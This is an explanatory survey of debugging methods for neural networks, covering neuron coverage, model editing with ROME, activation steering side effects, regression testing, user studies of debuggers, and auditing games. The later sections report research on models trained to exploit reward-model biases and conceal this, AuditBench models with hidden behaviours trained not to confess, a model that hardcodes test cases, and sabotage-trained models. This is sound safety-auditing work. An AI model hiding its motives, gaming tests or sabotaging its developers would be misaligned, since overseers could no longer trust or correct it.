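Coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program, usually as the share of lines that run at least once. A test can't reveal a defect in a line it never runs. Almost any input runs all of a neural network's code, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting the neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold.

Neuron coverage has had a poor record. *DeepXplore* reports that 10,000 test images of digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons. Coverage also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows a six-neuron network whose coverage on one input falls from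 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

They then generated 2,095 sets of altered images for eight networks. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only two of 64 comparisons, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier successes came from searching directly for inputs that fool the network, which would probably have found errors without using coverage.

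A newer measure avoids thresholds by calculating how much the neurons' activations vary, separately and together. But *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

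*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared seven coverage measures on five transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so coverage mostly reflects whether an input is new. It can't show that an answer is wrong, but it usually rose with the variety of the inputs, so it may help a tester notice that a set of prompts is too uniform.

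### Does a successful repair prove where the fault was?

Zeller asks for stronger proof than a ranking. He writes that "the proof of the error is in the fix", and changing `argc` to `argc - 1` provides that proof because the failure disappears. But writing a huge number into the memory cell after the array would also make `sample` print 11 14, while leaving the defect in place and possibly overwriting another variable. A programmer can recognise this as a workaround by reading the code, whereas a researcher who edits a network can't easily tell a workaround from a repair.

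Causal tracing seemed to offer a guide to where to edit, because it shows which layers carry a fact. The editing method ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing, changes one matrix $W$ in an MLP. Let $k$ be the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and let $v$ be an output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME replaces $W$ with

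$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,c^\top}{c^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. ROME calculates the vector $c$ from $k$ and activations on many other texts, so that the edit changes the matrix's outputs on those texts as little as possible.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one, trying nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the score is $(p'-p)/(1-p)$. They then calculated how much of the variation in this score they could predict:

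| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Strength of causal tracing at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing results were even slightly harder to change. The correlation was −0.13.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even in the case most favourable to tracing, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

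Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is during a forward pass, and Hase and colleagues do not conclude that it is wrong. Editing, however, requires a place where a change can alter the answer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Their experiments cover only short factual statements and models with up to 6 billion parameters.

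*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines whether a successful edit shows that the edited location was special. An earlier method made the model Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding vectors to the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Editing these heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones with vectors calculated in the same way, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads represent truthfulness.

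The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to random heads then often worked as well as edits to the selected ones, and about as well as training all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these each matched the full training, so success with one head doesn't show that truthfulness is located only there.

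Any edit that researchers have optimised for the result they want provides weaker evidence, because training can build a new mechanism at the chosen place. Activation patching is less vulnerable to this problem because it copies values that the network produced itself.

Where a repair is made may still affect how well it lasts. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues edited only the components that earlier research had identified as looking up facts. These edits held up better than other edits when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format or tried to teach it to the model again. Hase and colleagues found no benefit from tracing, even on rephrased prompts, so the outcome may depend on how researchers choose the location.

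### Side effects of steering

Steering doesn't change the weights, but it can change more than the intended behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, and steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards each behaviour for which they had a working vector. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

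On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others. These changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Much of the change followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse.

Researchers sometimes predict side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, but the angle explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. It can't predict them in general, because the angle from A to B is the same as from B to A, while the effects may differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through the layers and applying probes to the result. Among the side effects it flagged as large,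 their method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases.

A developer who wants different behaviour can also ask for it in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making the answers of two versions of Gemma 2 express a given concept. The following results are for the 2-billion-parameter version. Scores range from 0 to 2, and losses are relative to the unmodified model.

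| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (fewer concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
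| DiffMean, the difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, but its answers more often strayed from the question. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also did more damage, as measured by a combined score of 11 side effects. DiffMean, which requires the least training, was worse than the prompt in every column.

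The models are small and date from 2024, and expressing a concept is different from correcting a fault. Steering also lets a developer adjust the strength of the effect continuously, which is difficult with a prompt. Even so, anyone proposing to repair a model by changing its activations should first show that a well-written prompt does not fix the fault.

### A regression test for an edited network

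After changing a program, programmers do *regression testing*: they rerun its old tests to check that what worked before still works. They can sometimes skip tests of code that doesn't depend on the change. They can rarely do this with a neural network, because an edit in one layer can affect almost any output.

The test should start with the original failure and paraphrases of it, then cover similar cases that should stay the same. If an edit moves Paris to another country, the model should still place Marseille in France. An edit that changes only one sentence has not really corrected the fact, because some other answers should also change, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

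The test also has to cover abilities that seem unrelated. Yang and colleagues test general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, social bias, and whether the model refuses harmful requests, and they repeat some of these tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most steering methods had about the same intended effect in those languages as in English but made the answers less relevant and less fluent, so testing only in English would have underestimated the damage.

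Steering needs separate tests on long answers, because later tokens attend to the keys and values of steered tokens and small disturbances could build up. *VERS* (2026) examines this for a method that suppresses expressions of doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. The method removed 99–100% of detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, so the effect did not fade. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect, so it depended on the vector's direction. But the paper cites other work in which steering at every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

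Developers should repeat the whole test after any further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes experiments on five models in which researchers built a steering vector into each model's weights and then fine-tuned the model for ordinary purposes. The fine-tuning could undo much of the change in behaviour while leaving the edit to the weights almost intact. A developer who only checked that the edit was still there would not notice that the repair had stopped working.

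A developer should compare a model's answers one by one before and after an edit, because the average score can stay the same while individual answers change. If the model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both times, the edit may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected 50 answers and spoiled 50 others. The developer should also test an edit of the same size at a random place or in a random direction. If that edit removes the failure equally well, the original repair's success is weak evidence of where the fault was.

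Zeller recommends the most general fix available, because a change that removes one failure may leave related ones. For a neural network, this often means changing the training data. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, a steering vector against Russian might have hidden the symptom but would have left the mismatched training examples in place for the next model.

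## Whether debugging tools help the people and AI agents who use them

A debugging tool can report everything correctly and still not help, because programmers may never open it or may look at the defect without recognising it. Researchers test how useful a tool is by giving people a faulty program and comparing how they do with and without the tool. They have recently begun running similar tests with AI agents that investigate faulty language models.

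### What programmers use

Many programmers debug with *print statements*, lines they add to a program to display a value as it runs. *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (Beller, Spruit and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 176 software developers. Of these, 81% said they used the debugger built into their programming environment, and 72% said they used print statements. The researchers also recorded what 458 developers did in two popular environments over about two months. Only 29% of them started the debugger.

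The gap between the two results is probably smaller than it looks. People interested in debugging were more likely to answer the survey. Half of the recorded developers took part for six days or less, so some may have had nothing to debug. The recording software also couldn't detect print statements.

Even those who opened the debugger used only a few of its features. Of the 4,544 breakpoints they set, 93% were ordinary line breakpoints and fewer than 2% were watchpoints on a variable. Nobody set a hit count. They changed a variable's value, as the programmer did with `size` in `sample`, only four times. In about 5% of debugging sessions, they may have stepped past the point of interest and had to start again, which a time-travel debugger would have made unnecessary.

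Developers who prefer print statements do so with good reason, because print statements work in every language, while a debugger may be unavailable or may change the order in which a program's threads run. One respondent compared print statements to travelling on foot and a debugger to taking a plane, because you can reach more places on foot but can't get as far. A hook that only saves an activation for later is much like a print statement.

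### Whyline users against breakpoint users

*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, by Ko and Myers, describes a 2009 test of the Whyline, a tool that answers questions about a program's output. The participants were 20 master's students in software engineering, who typically had a year and a half of industry experience. Half used the Whyline, and the others had breakpoints, stepping and print statements in an otherwise identical interface. Each student had 30 minutes for each of two real bugs in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program that none of them knew.

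The easier task was to remove a useless checkbox from a window. Searching the code for the checkbox's label failed because the program kept its labels in a compressed file. Whyline users could click on the checkbox and ask where it came from, which usually took one or two questions. In the harder task, a list of classes (the units that make up a Java program) left out any class that had the same name as another.

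| | Whyline | Breakpoints and print statements |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the checkbox task | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Solved the class list task | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Typical number of text searches, checkbox task | 0.5 | 7 |
| Typical number of text searches, class list task | 1 | 8 |

On the checkbox task, Whyline users were also about twice as fast as the other group. People in that group often read the routine that contained the bug, decided it was unimportant and never came back to it.

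The differences are large for such a small study, but neither group could edit the program, as programmers often do to test an idea. The results also may not hold for people who know the code. Whyline users rarely asked "why didn't" questions, some of which took up to a minute to answer.

In the class list task, Whyline users who found the right routine still needed considerable time to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers conclude that the Whyline helps people find the buggy code but doesn't explain why it is buggy, because the tool has no information about what the program is supposed to do.

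### Looking at the faulty line without seeing the fault

Most research on automated debugging evaluates tools without studying how programmers use them. It measures how high a tool places the faulty line in a ranked list, and assumes that anyone who reaches the line will immediately understand the fault. Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, call this assumption "perfect bug understanding". They tested it in 2011 with 34 graduate students, several of whom had worked in industry.

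Their tool ranked the lines of a program with Tarantula, the formula that Eniser and colleagues later applied to neurons. Clicking on an entry opened that line of code. The students had up to 30 minutes for each of two tasks. One was to repair a Tetris game in which the square block moved upwards when the player rotated it. The other was to find out why NanoXML, a library for reading XML files, reported a supposed mismatch between two tags and rejected a file.

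In the main experiment, 24 students used the ranked list for one task and only an ordinary debugger for the other. With the list, students were about a minute and a half faster on Tetris and about two minutes faster on NanoXML, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who completed both tasks, those with the list solved Tetris in 8 minutes 51 seconds on average, compared with 14 minutes 28 seconds without it. That difference was significant, but Parnin and Orso divided the students by performance after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the full groups.

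In the logs, ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, and only one of them then stopped using the tool. The other nine went on using it for another ten minutes on average, so finding the line was not enough for them to understand the fault.

Parnin and Orso also tested another ten students and changed the rankings for half of them, moving the faulty line from 7th to 35th place in Tetris and from 83rd to 16th in NanoXML. Neither change had a significant effect. Ten students are too few to show that rank doesn't matter, but four of them got around the worse ranking in Tetris by opening a higher-ranked line in the same routine. Students in the main experiment also jumped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their own idea of the cause.

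In NanoXML, the line ranked 83rd is within the top 2% of 4,408 lines, but several students gave up on the list because it contained too many irrelevant lines. Parnin and Orso therefore recommend judging tools by absolute rank rather than percentage. Absolute rank matters even more for neural networks, because the top 2% of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons would be 32,000 neurons, and a neuron is harder to understand than a line of Java.

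The list may also have helped students avoid workarounds. Quite a few students without it hid the Tetris failure by changing the code that rotates blocks, without fixing the actual defect, a wrong setting for the square block. No student who used the list proposed such a workaround.

### Debugger interfaces for neural networks

Several tools let people use interpretability methods through a graphical interface. LM-Debugger, which Mor Geva and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows how each layer of a GPT-2 model changes the ranking of possible next tokens. A user can see which MLP neurons contributed most and which tokens they promote, and can switch them on or off to see how the prediction changes.

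OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in 2024, lets users ask questions much like the Whyline's, such as why a small language model produced one token and not another. It displays the neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder entries that mattered most, along with automatically written labels. The user can disable any of them and run the model again.

Comgra and iNNspector are meant more for people who design and train networks. Comgra records activations and gradients and arranges them in a diagram of the network, so a developer can check a new idea without repeating the run. iNNspector lets users compare whole models and then inspect single layers and neurons. Neuronpedia, the website for exploring attribution graphs, has also offered natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models since May 2026.

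Goodfire launched Silico in April 2026 to make model building more like software engineering. An interface can make experiments on the weights much faster, but a trained network has no specification, and an interface cannot supply one.

There is much less evidence about whether these interfaces help people than about what they can display. The iNNspector paper reports a user study in which deep learning developers and data analysts found the system effective and usable. The LM-Debugger paper relies on worked examples, which can show that an expert can explain a chosen prediction, but not whether someone with an unexplained fault would find its cause. A stronger test could follow the Whyline experiment and have two groups investigate the same faulty network, with only one group using the tool.

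### Finding a hidden motive

*Auditing games* come closest to testing whether tools for inspecting neural networks help their users. Researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, then ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the fault, they can measure how often users find it with each set of tools.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for this purpose, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used. The model first learned from invented documents about a study of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. The documents listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.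 To win the game, the auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting what it learned about reward models, not just notice that it favors chocolate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams of human researchers succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. This suggests that access helps, but four teams is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

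An AI agent can play the same game many times because it starts each run without knowing the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. However, the developers had used the same game while improving the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

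The interpretability tools and the data search were both important to these wins, but their effects were hard to separate. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that the autoencoder had partly served as a way to search the training data. For their own test, they trained a sparse autoencoder and an NLA only on general text.

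Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which typically won by provoking an odd behaviour and then inspecting it with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). For example, it might ask for a recipe, notice that the recipe included chocolate, and apply the NLA to the answer. The NLA then sometimes described the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

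This is the clearest evidence that access to internals can help an investigator, although even the agents with NLAs failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained to read. An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. The scoring matters too, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier set of grading rules so that evidence from a model's internals would count, which they thought the old rules gave too little credit. They adjusted the automatic grader to agree with their own judgements of 22 reports before using it on all runs.

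NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its underlying cause, which is where the Whyline was weakest. NLAs could do this because the model had learned an explanation of its own behaviour from the invented documents. A model with an accidental fault may contain no such explanation.

When agents had access to training data, the best strategy could be much simpler. The invented documents were in the *pretraining* data, the large body of text a model learns from first. Agents that could search only this data often looked for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. For these agents, the NLA was "almost a distraction". Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected to find the cause in the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

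### Comparing tools on 56 models

A single faulty model can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, because models taught with documents had confessed in response to about half of the test prompts.

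An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. After each investigation, it could name up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if one was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

The most successful tools made the model produce something other than a normal answer, such as a continuation of raw text or the user's next message, without using the model's internals. A third method, *prefilling*, supplied the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. In the "assisted" versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts each time the agent used the tool.

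| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Having a model write the user's message worked especially well when the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. It had learned from conversations with such users, so it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped.

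Five tools read or changed activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on the model's training. Some models had learned to hide a behaviour only by imitating suitable answers. For these, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned the behaviour from documents, but changed it by less than one percentage point if the model had learned it from conversations. Other models had also learned from examples of confessions marked as bad, and for these the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest models were those that had this extra training and had learned the behaviour from conversations. For them, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

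AuditBench is good evidence about the particular tools it tested but weaker evidence about what an interactive debugger could achieve, so it does not show that access to internals is useless. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle gave the agent readings from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The agent could not provoke a suspicious answer and then inspect the activations behind it, which the agents with NLAs could do. This is more like giving a programmer a printed log than a debugger. The assisted tools could generate new prompts to follow up a hint from the agent.

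### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One reason is that agents often neglected their tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never did. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. Assistance helped partly because the agent no longer had to make these decisions.

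Other tools misled agents. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents then investigated these false leads. In another test, agents received summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the model. These agents questioned the model about a third as often as agents without summaries. The summaries helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with summaries recognised a model that gives in to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 runs without summaries. But they recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without summaries.

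Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed to the right area, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. They had much the same difficulty as the students who clicked on the faulty line and kept looking.

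Sometimes an agent did connect a tool's output to the model's behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which displayed features related to AI governance and regulation. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the assisted tools that didn't use the model's internals.

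Agents better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models and is now more than a year old, may narrow the gap. They might make better use of a list of features, but they might also think of better questions to ask in ordinary chat. Only a new comparison can show whether access to internals would become more useful or less.

### Harmless models and accidental faults

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent can make up to nine wrong guesses without a penalty, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's audits. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Flipping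 a coin for each model would get all five right only 3% of the time. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so this was easier than finding a fault that a model hides.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model check 11,060 transcripts of the agents' investigations for unplanned behaviour. In about a fifth of them, the model under investigation continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models the researchers had trained on both good and bad examples. They found that, on average, 11.2% of the examples in that training data had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been.

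They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. On a test designed to provoke the fault, the share of flagged responses from the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms. Reading transcripts and training data was enough to find this defect, without anyone inspecting activations.
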